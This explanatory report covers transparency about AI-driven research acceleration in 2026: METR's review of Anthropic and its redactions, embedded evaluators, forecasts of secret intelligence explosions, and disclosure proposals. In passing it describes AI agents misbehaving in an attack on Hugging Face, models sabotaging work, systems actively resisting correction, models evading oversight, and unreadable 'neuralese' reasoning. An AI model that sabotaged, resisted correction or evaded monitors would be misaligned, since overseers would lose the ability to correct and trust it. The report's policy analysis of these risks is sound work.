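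The safety reason is plausible, because a rival could learn where to put its own agents from records showing which uses of AI sped up pretraining. Rivals can already infer from METR's conclusion that heavy use of AI in research is worthwhile, but most of them believed that anyway.

The same secrecy serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction, or whether Anthropic removed only what would help a competitor. Some of the information may have been less sensitive than it seemed. METR had seen data on the strength of Anthropic's pretrained models, and Anthropic published a series of pretraining scores on 4 December, after OpenAI released its perplexity figures.

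METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that some subjects are easier to report openly than others. Cotra wrote that METR had published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Unlike evidence about why research has sped up, evidence about how agents misbehaved gives a rival little help in building a stronger model.

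Cotra also argued that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. This is a much stronger argument for publishing how a company monitors its research agents than for publishing what caused a speed-up. A reviewer could reasonably accept broad redactions about the cause of a speed-up but resist redactions about monitoring.

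One remedy is to show the full report to people who can act on it. thezvi thought Congress should ask to see it and endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

METR can also publish evidence that no developer has a reason to redact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Anyone with an account can examine the same models, though the paper's full title adds that their abilities "are getting harder to measure".

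### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal, and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development, by the time AI doubled the pace of the company's research, the threshold in its safety policy. So announcing that it had crossed the threshold would have drawbacks for the company.

Anthropic's public position moved quickly in the autumn.

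| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic, to investors: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: the July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, has not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic, to investors: the company has met it |

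The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's system card assessed a single model, while its second prospectus amendment concerned the direction of its research. In the amendment, Anthropic explained that it had reached its decision by considering how fast its research was moving in general and how strong it expected its next models to be, not by looking at how its existing models had performed. In the system card, it called its judgement of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain".

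Critics thought Anthropic should have gone further. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra said the company had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected to the system card. He conceded that METR's estimate was for Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the slightly older Model 3. The early version of Model 3 that METR was given to test was also better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. But he thought the models were close enough that Anthropic could not be confident in its answer.

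Anthropic's threshold requires AI to cause the doubling, and METR's central figures don't settle whether it has. If research is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, short of a doubling. If research is moving at 3 times its old pace, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same share means AI alone has raised it to 2.6 times, more than a doubling. The answer depends on an estimate with a wide range and on a percentage whose supporting evidence is mostly secret.

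Anthropic told the public that its newest model had not met the threshold, and a day later it told investors that the company had. Someone who read only the system card could have missed the stronger warning in the prospectus. The warning may have been stronger there because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material risk, and nobody has a comparable claim over a system card.

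On 5 November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress, its position relative to its safety policy and new security measures. By early December the company had covered much of this in separate documents. The prospectus amendment gave its position relative to the policy, the announcement of 30 November described a delay and new precautions, and Kaplan's essay of 4 December included scores for unreleased models. None of these documents gave outsiders the evidence behind METR's estimate of how much AI contributes.

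### METR's earlier reviews

Anthropic had been letting METR read its risk reports for a year. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued in its report that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 secretly undermining people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. In March 2026 it gave METR an unredacted report on the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

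METR was harsher in May about the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any specific redactions. But METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

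The November assessment addressed some of those criticisms by giving METR the underlying data, which also made the redactions much more important. METR could criticise a company's summary in public when that was all it had, but after it saw the data, the most useful things it knew were also the ones Anthropic most wanted to protect.

Two reviews in the autumn show how the terms varied even within one company. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, using the same kind of connection as software customers. METR drafted a summary for the model's system card, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

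Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers can know that a company used such powers sparingly only if the reviewer tells them.

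### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and on 15 October the company announced the details. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

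Anthropic cannot veto what these evaluators publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can criticise them in public without revealing the missing information. These terms gave METR more freedom than it had in its study of research speed, which began earlier and let Anthropic remove anything non-public. But if the permitted categories of redaction include details of how Anthropic trains its models, the company could still make many of the same cuts.

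Anthropic divided its reviewers into three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the reviewer can object publicly |
| Highest, held by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about a role.

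The terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

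UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relayed Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison worked against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, while six people would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. Banks also can't choose their examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

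Permanent access makes a capability jump easier to detect, because evaluators who work in the building every day could learn of a new model at about the same time as the staff. The autumn study ended on 29 October and METR reported a week later, so the study did not cover a model that Anthropic finished in November.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also promised to embed outside evaluators, and it has given METR access for particular tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessing its risks before OpenAI released it. The report also sets out a plan to assess each AI company as a whole, because a review of one model can miss what the company does with all its models.

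In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. But the companies tested only models that were already on sale, so neither learned about the other's internal progress. A competitor would also be a poor choice to review that progress.

METR's November report covers only Anthropic. For OpenAI, the public has the perplexity scores the company chose to publish and its own estimate of its rate of improvement, with no independent check against its internal data on compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic therefore gave outsiders stronger evidence of acceleration than its main rival did and drew the headlines about a company speeding up during calls for a slowdown.

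Google has publicly committed to less. It signed the White House accord, but the deadline for hiring an outside auditor had not arrived by early December.

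## Predictions of secret progress and proposals against it

Outside review lasts only as long as a developer keeps inviting reviewers. Some writers expect developers to stop inviting them when research speeds up sharply, since developers would then have the most to lose from disclosure. Several proposals try to prevent this by making disclosure less harmful to developers or secrecy less useful.

### Kokotajlo's prediction

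In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that there was a good chance someone would train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of the decade. He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected its existence to stay secret for some months by default, with only a few isolated teams, the company's leaders and its security staff knowing what the newest systems could do. The leaders would then try to prolong the secrecy while they used the AGI to automate research and build stronger systems.

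Kokotajlo expected the AI developer's leaders to fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder and, privately, a forced shutdown. He still thought they would tell the White House, because if the president knew nothing and an employee spoke out, the government might close the project. A president who had already approved the project would see the employee as a traitor and could help discredit the warning. He also expected the White House to consult few outside experts, because each one might leak.

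Kokotajlo thought secrecy made people more likely to lose control of the AI. A few dozen people would judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They might have to choose, for instance, between a powerful system and a weaker one whose reasoning they could monitor. Developers can find and fix the flaws in some systems, but other systems try to stop them. He argued that a single case of active resistance could be catastrophic in a highly capable system with broad access, and he expected hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such cases.

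Openness would bring in more people to look for the flaws, and he guessed that it would add 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. If each reviewer had a 2 percent chance of noticing a flaw, 30 reviewers working independently would find it 45 percent of the time, and 300 would almost always find it. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller, and no number of reviewers would help if nobody knew how to detect the flaw.

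He also worried about concentrated power, which would be a danger even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted. Whoever controlled the AI could use it to take over the government, or abuse it in smaller ways, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for their own reckless decisions.

One reader replied that openness would not solve this, because whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power whether or not the public is watching, and no existing process would let humanity as a whole choose those goals. This is a good reason to doubt that disclosure is sufficient, but it does little to support secrecy, since courts and legislatures can't restrain a project they don't know about.

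Kokotajlo's prediction also assumed that a company could train AGI in secret. He conceded that he would be wrong if the training required learning from millions of customer interactions.

### How a company could hide an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI systems soon surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how a company might keep one secret, and judges this somewhat unlikely but plausible. The argument has four steps:

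1. The best model becomes more useful for research than for sale, so the company no longer needs to show it to customers.
2. AI workers replace most of the people who would otherwise know about the project.
3. The company pays for the work with private capital and sales of weaker models.
4. The explosion is over within months, before warnings lead anyone to act.

The second step answers the objection that a large project has too many insiders to stay secret. The post describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret North Korean military project who can't leave the site, takes regular lie detector tests and may be reading fake news about the rest of the project. Such measures are hard to impose on people but easy to impose on AI workers, whose conversations a company can record and whose memories it can erase. The company could move junior researchers to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave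 of departures, and use AI to monitor the remaining staff for leaks.

One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would treat their staff this way or reorganise so quickly. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests another weakness, because AI workers keep secrets only if their employer can control them.

Another objection is that developers need to keep raising money, which is easier in public. The post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, such as the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon gas project, at $54 billion. A company could also sell limited access to businesses that earn a lot from each skilled employee, such as trading firms.

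Money is less of an obstacle now than when the post appeared in 2025. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments exceeded its commitments due within a year by about $62 billion. That is well inside the post's main range, and the company has since raised more by selling shares. Such a company could stop trying to impress investors for a while, though it would still need revenue from customers to pay its regular bills.

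Data centres are hard to hide, but the post argues that the company would not need to hide them. It would build most of them before the explosion began, and a data centre running research agents looks much like one serving customers. An outsider might calculate that the company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but would need to know how much each public model consumes and how many people use it.

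Warnings from staff might not work either. According to the post, people would probably dismiss a researcher who announced that AI was massively speeding up research, because they have heard so much hype. A commenter added that a company could stage false leaks to make real ones less believable, but thought a whistleblower could overcome this disbelief by bringing logs, model outputs or internal papers, which made the author somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers. But publishing such documents is what trade secrets law and confidentiality agreements most clearly forbid.

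The post gives weaker answers to two other objections. One is that if training requires customer interactions, the company has to keep serving an up-to-date model. The other is that if foreign spies would find out anyway, the home government has less reason to want secrecy. The author called both objections reasonable but not fatal.

A commenter thought the scenario required a sudden leap in ability. The author replied that progress could feel steady inside a company and sudden outside it. For example, a company that releases a model every six months normally shows the public six months of progress at a time. If its research becomes four times as fast and its release schedule stays the same, each release brings two years of progress at the old pace, though staff saw the improvement week by week.

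The commenter also argued that competition lowers the value of extra intelligence, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The commenter added that the evidence so far was against secrecy. The point about cheap models applies mainly to sales. A developer that uses a model for its own research gains from even a small advantage if it helps build the next model sooner.

### The predictions and 2026

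The predictions were half right about 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that their progress had sped up, and Anthropic described unreleased models within weeks of finishing them. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence about what caused the speedup, and OpenAI kept its specific research advances secret. Neither company claimed to have AGI, so 2026 provides evidence about only the early part of either scenario.

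A faster jump would leave less time for anyone to report it. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a week later. At twice the ordinary pace, a company would make 24 weeks of ordinary progress in those 12 weeks. At ten times the pace it would make 120 weeks of ordinary progress, so the reviewer's earliest observations would be more than two years of ordinary progress out of date.

The more decisive a capability jump, the less the penalties for hiding it would deter a company. Fines, lawsuits and angry customers would matter much less to a company that expects to be permanently ahead by the time anyone finds out than to one that expects to compete with the same rivals next year. A company expecting a permanent lead would also have more to lose from an early announcement, because it would give rivals and governments their last chance to respond.

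### Public reporting at a capability threshold

Kokotajlo's first proposal was for chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He also wanted voluntary commitments and government rules on disclosure. Once an internal model reached a set score on named benchmarks, the developer would publish its best internal results on every capability it was tracking.

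The developer would also owe the public three other things:

- monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers to every model still in internal use
- an up-to-date safety case, meaning a document that explains why the company thinks it isn't endangering people
- freedom for employees to criticise the safety case without asking permission

A rule like this reduces the competitive disadvantage of disclosure, because rivals that reach the threshold must report too. Developers can agree to it more easily before anyone knows who will get there first. Suppose three developers are equally likely to make the first big jump, and that reporting it would set the leader back by 6 units and benefit each of the others by 4. Before the jump, each developer expects to gain (−6 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 0.7, from the rule. After the jump, the leader knows it will lose 6 and refuses.

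The proposal does little to reduce companies' fear of the government, since officials would read the same report. It is meant to make it harder for companies to stay silent. Ten thousand researchers using the models could notice if the published scores were too low, and employees could say so. But the researchers could not check a model that the company left off the list.

Current laws require some reports about internal use, mostly to officials, but they don't require a report when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A bill in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would set a faster deadline for reporting incidents. According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious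 threats within 48 hours. Lawmakers could add a capability threshold to the list of reportable events, so that elected officials would learn when a model crossed it, even if the public didn't.

The threshold is the weakest part of the design. A developer can delay reaching a benchmark score by not running the benchmark. If the threshold requires judgement, people can argue over whether it has been met, as they did in November over Anthropic's own threshold for AI-driven research. Fixed dates for testing would help, especially if an outside reviewer ran the tests.

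Readers of the AI Futures Project essay worried that researchers might misuse the models. When a defender of the plan suggested monitoring use of the models, one critic agreed that this could work if people also audited about 0.1 percent of the transcripts. If each of the 10,000 researchers produced 100 transcripts a day, auditors would have to read 1,000 a day, which a modest team could manage with help from AI.

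The critic also worried that forced openness could hurt careful companies more than reckless ones, because companies that spend heavily on protecting their secrets may be the ones that spend most on safety. There is little evidence either way, but the concern is a reason to apply the rule to every leading developer at once.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* objects to one item on Kokotajlo's list, arguing that publishing only safety cases would harm public understanding. It favours reports that gather the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. Anthropic's August report showed that this format doesn't guarantee candour either.

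### A common metric and reciprocal publication

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers publish a comparable measure of pretraining progress and eventually agree on limits. This could mainly reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to publish, although reciprocity alone may not be enough.

Suppose each of two developers loses 5 when its rival sees its scores, gains 3 from seeing the rival's, and gains another 4 from having a shared measure if both publish. Each gets 2 if both publish and 0 if neither does. But if its rival has already published, a developer gets 3 by staying silent and only 2 by publishing. Both therefore stay silent unless each can make its publication depend on the other's. A neutral organisation could solve this by collecting the scores in confidence and releasing them only after everyone had submitted.

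OpenAI published first without any such guarantee. Microsoft and Anthropic followed within two weeks, but Google did not. ITHome's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman also promised to share pretraining progress on a common test set. These responses suggest that the invented example is too pessimistic about companies that care about their reputation for safety. They also came while several chief executives were publicly asking for a slower race.

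An auditor could check the scores by running each developer's models on a secret test set. The text would have to be newer than the models' training data, since a model that had already seen it would score too well. Each score should include the date when pretraining ended. Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's scores by release date, which shows when a model went on sale but not how long the company had been using it.

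Compute is easier to measure than perplexity, but a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred to base pacing on perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A reporting rule based only on perplexity, however, would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributed to later training and reasoning. Hindustan Times also questioned whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a shared limit.

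Knowing more about rivals can even make it harder for developers to stop. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarised a model of firms racing toward a disaster. If the firms trust each other very little, they always race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster, and as transparency improves, the chance of stopping early can disappear and then return.

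An example with invented numbers shows why. A developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival would keep racing if it stopped. Losing the race would do it 20 units of harm, so stopping first carries an expected harm of 6 units. Each month of racing adds 2 units of expected harm by raising the risk of disaster. Whether the developer does better by stopping first or by racing until it can confirm that the rival has stopped depends on how long confirmation takes.

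| Time to confirm that the rival has stopped | Cost of waiting for confirmation | Cost of stopping first | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | Stops first |
| 2 months | 4 | 6 | Waits, and so does its rival |
| 1 week | About 0.5 | Almost 0, because it can resume before losing the race | Stops first |

If real developers behave like this, publishing scores every few months might encourage waiting but be too infrequent to enforce an agreement. Enforcing limits on development would then require something closer to continuous monitoring.

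### Legal protection for listed companies

When a publicly traded developer publishes a safety measurement, investors' lawyers can examine it for grounds to sue. A safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain conditions, could reduce this risk. It might cover developers that publish capability scores using an agreed method, even if the scores later prove misleading or investors ask why an earlier filing left them out. Knowingly false statements would remain illegal, and the SEC could use outside auditors to check the method.

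The new state AI laws strengthen the case for such a rule. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) explains that companies now write safety frameworks, transparency reports and confidential risk submissions for different audiences on different schedules. If these documents differ from a company's SEC filings, the company could face claims under both the AI laws and securities, fraud or consumer protection law. It can reduce this risk by saying as little as possible in all of its disclosures.

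The closest proposals have other purposes. In a speech on 17 February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins complained that the risk sections of company reports had grown far beyond the two or three pages regulators expected in 2005. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) considers whether a safe harbor for shorter sections would mean softer enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reported that companies wanted the safe harbor to protect them from opportunistic lawsuits, while investors wanted to keep robust disclosure. Such a general safe harbor could lead AI developers to tell investors less. A useful one would have to protect only companies that published specific measurements.

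Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill covers civil claims over AI used in professions, not claims by shareholders, but Congress could attach the same condition to protections in securities law.

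Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would rely more on disclosure duties, using materiality standards and incident reporting modeled on the cybersecurity rules. Extending the four-day deadline for material cyberattacks to material capability jumps would close the gap of several months between a jump and the next regular report. A safe harbor could make companies less reluctant to give details.

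A legal safe harbor would probably make only a modest difference. Suppose publishing old scores gave Anthropic's investors a 1 percent chance of winning $10 on each of the 980 million shares sold. The expected cost would be $98 million, which is small for a company with more than $100 billion in cash. The legal risk didn't stop Anthropic from publishing its pretraining scores in December. A safe harbor would do nothing for OpenAI while its shares remain unlisted, and it could shield a company that published only its reassuring measurements.

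### Compulsory access for rivals

A proposal called internal model transparency would take away much of the reward for secret progress. A developer that used a model internally would have to offer it to researchers at competing developers. Trusted outside evaluators might also get access, but the general public wouldn't.

The proposal rests on the idea that a model good at coding helps its owner in every other field. Suppose Google DeepMind leads in scientific AI and Anthropic leads in coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to speed up its research and eventually overtake DeepMind in science. DeepMind therefore has to automate its own research, whatever the risks, or fall behind. Developers already guard this advantage. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025, while OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code.

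If DeepMind could use Anthropic's model, it would get as much help with coding as Anthropic does and could combine that with its own better scientific data. It would then be ahead of Anthropic in science without having paid to develop the coding model. Each developer would therefore prefer to let someone else build the best research model and spend its own money on things it didn't have to share, such as data. The author expects every developer to invest less in automating AI research, which would slow progress without an order from a regulator.

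Suppose a new research model costs $5 billion to build and would earn its owner $10 billion, with $7 billion coming from pulling ahead of rivals and $3 billion from better products. The developer would build it and make a $5 billion profit. Compulsory access would remove the $7 billion, so the developer would lose $2 billion by building the model. If the product revenue were $6 billion instead, the developer would still make $1 billion and would build it. The author accepts that compulsory access would not stop a model like this, since advanced coding models already earn developers a great deal of money.

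Compulsory access would also give developers less reason to hide a model from the public, since announcing a model that rivals already use would do almost no further harm to its developer's competitive position. Employees at several companies would know how good the model was, which would make it much harder to keep secret. Safety teams elsewhere might have raised earlier warnings about OpenAI's research prototype if they had been able to test it before the Hugging Face attack.

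The author warns that the policy would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. In the earlier example, a developer has a six-month lead and twice the normal pace of research. If shared access doubled the rival's pace as well, the lead would stay at six months instead of growing to 18. The policy would also put more companies near the frontier, which would make a slowdown harder to arrange. Any slowdown from lower investment would come later, and nobody has measured whether it would offset the initial acceleration.

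Regulators would need to check only that the model a company's own staff use is also available to its rivals, which is simpler than monitoring every experiment. The check would still be difficult, because a developer might supply a weakened version, charge an absurd price, or give the real model to so few employees that it could claim not to have deployed it. The rule would also need a list of companies entitled to access the model. An American rule could slow American companies while Chinese ones continued, so the author suggests that the two countries might eventually adopt it together, and expects China to like it because it favours those who are behind.

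### Total research transparency

The most radical proposal is to make the research itself public. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the public would see almost all algorithms, code and experiments at leading developers as soon as they existed.

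The *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how this could work without giving away the models. Developers would do all their training and experiments in special data centres monitored by American and Chinese officials. A closed database would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material that no person could view directly. Another database would hold the code, prompts and written reasoning of AI systems, and anyone could request items from it. Everything that left the data centres would go into a public record. The public could also buy computing time there to run experiments on unfinished models.

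Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would help protect the weights. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take almost 12 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. The public record would also contain a copy of whatever the thief sent. A request for a few pages of code would still take well under a second.

The plan compares total transparency with three alternatives and gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each regime that allows new training.

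| Regime | Who can see new research | New training allowed? | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, with redacted reports for the public | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
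| Ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing power | Nobody, since there is no such research | No | No estimate |

If these guesses are about right, redacting reports protects little. Researchers remember algorithms and take them home, so keeping most of the secrets would require confining the staff. The plan calls for full openness on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects using leaked methods. It acknowledges that it was not written by security experts, and a government that feared secret projects more could reasonably choose differently.

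Total transparency would remove a developer's competitive reason to hide a capability jump, because rivals would get the method anyway. The plan's example is "neuralese", in which an AI reasons in a form people can't read. Many researchers think that keeping AI reasoning readable helps safety, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does. If every company could see the others' research, each would know whether a rival was trying it, and none could keep the benefit to itself. If only government auditors could see the research, a company that had found a promising version would have an incentive to persuade them that it was safe.

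The public and rival companies would help with enforcement. A developer trying to disguise a forbidden training run would have to fool everyone who might examine the records, not just a few inspectors.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by a METR researcher, supports full research transparency, drawing on METR's work on an earlier report about several companies. METR had to decide in advance which questions mattered and justify each piece of information it wanted to publish. It couldn't ask open questions, such as how a company trained its models. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. When outside experts saw the material, they raised points the team had missed. A friend of the author compared the process to inspecting a building's security by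 asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

The same post calls the plan "a very tall order" because it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author expected a more limited system based on outside audits. The AI 2040 plan also predicts opposition from much of the American executive branch and from leading companies, which would have the most to hide and so the strongest reason to prevent it.

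Even if governments adopted total transparency, companies might avoid research that could embarrass them. A developer that had to publish every test of its models' misbehaviour might run fewer tests. The plan calls this "safety theater". Outsiders could run some of the missing tests themselves if they could afford the computing time.
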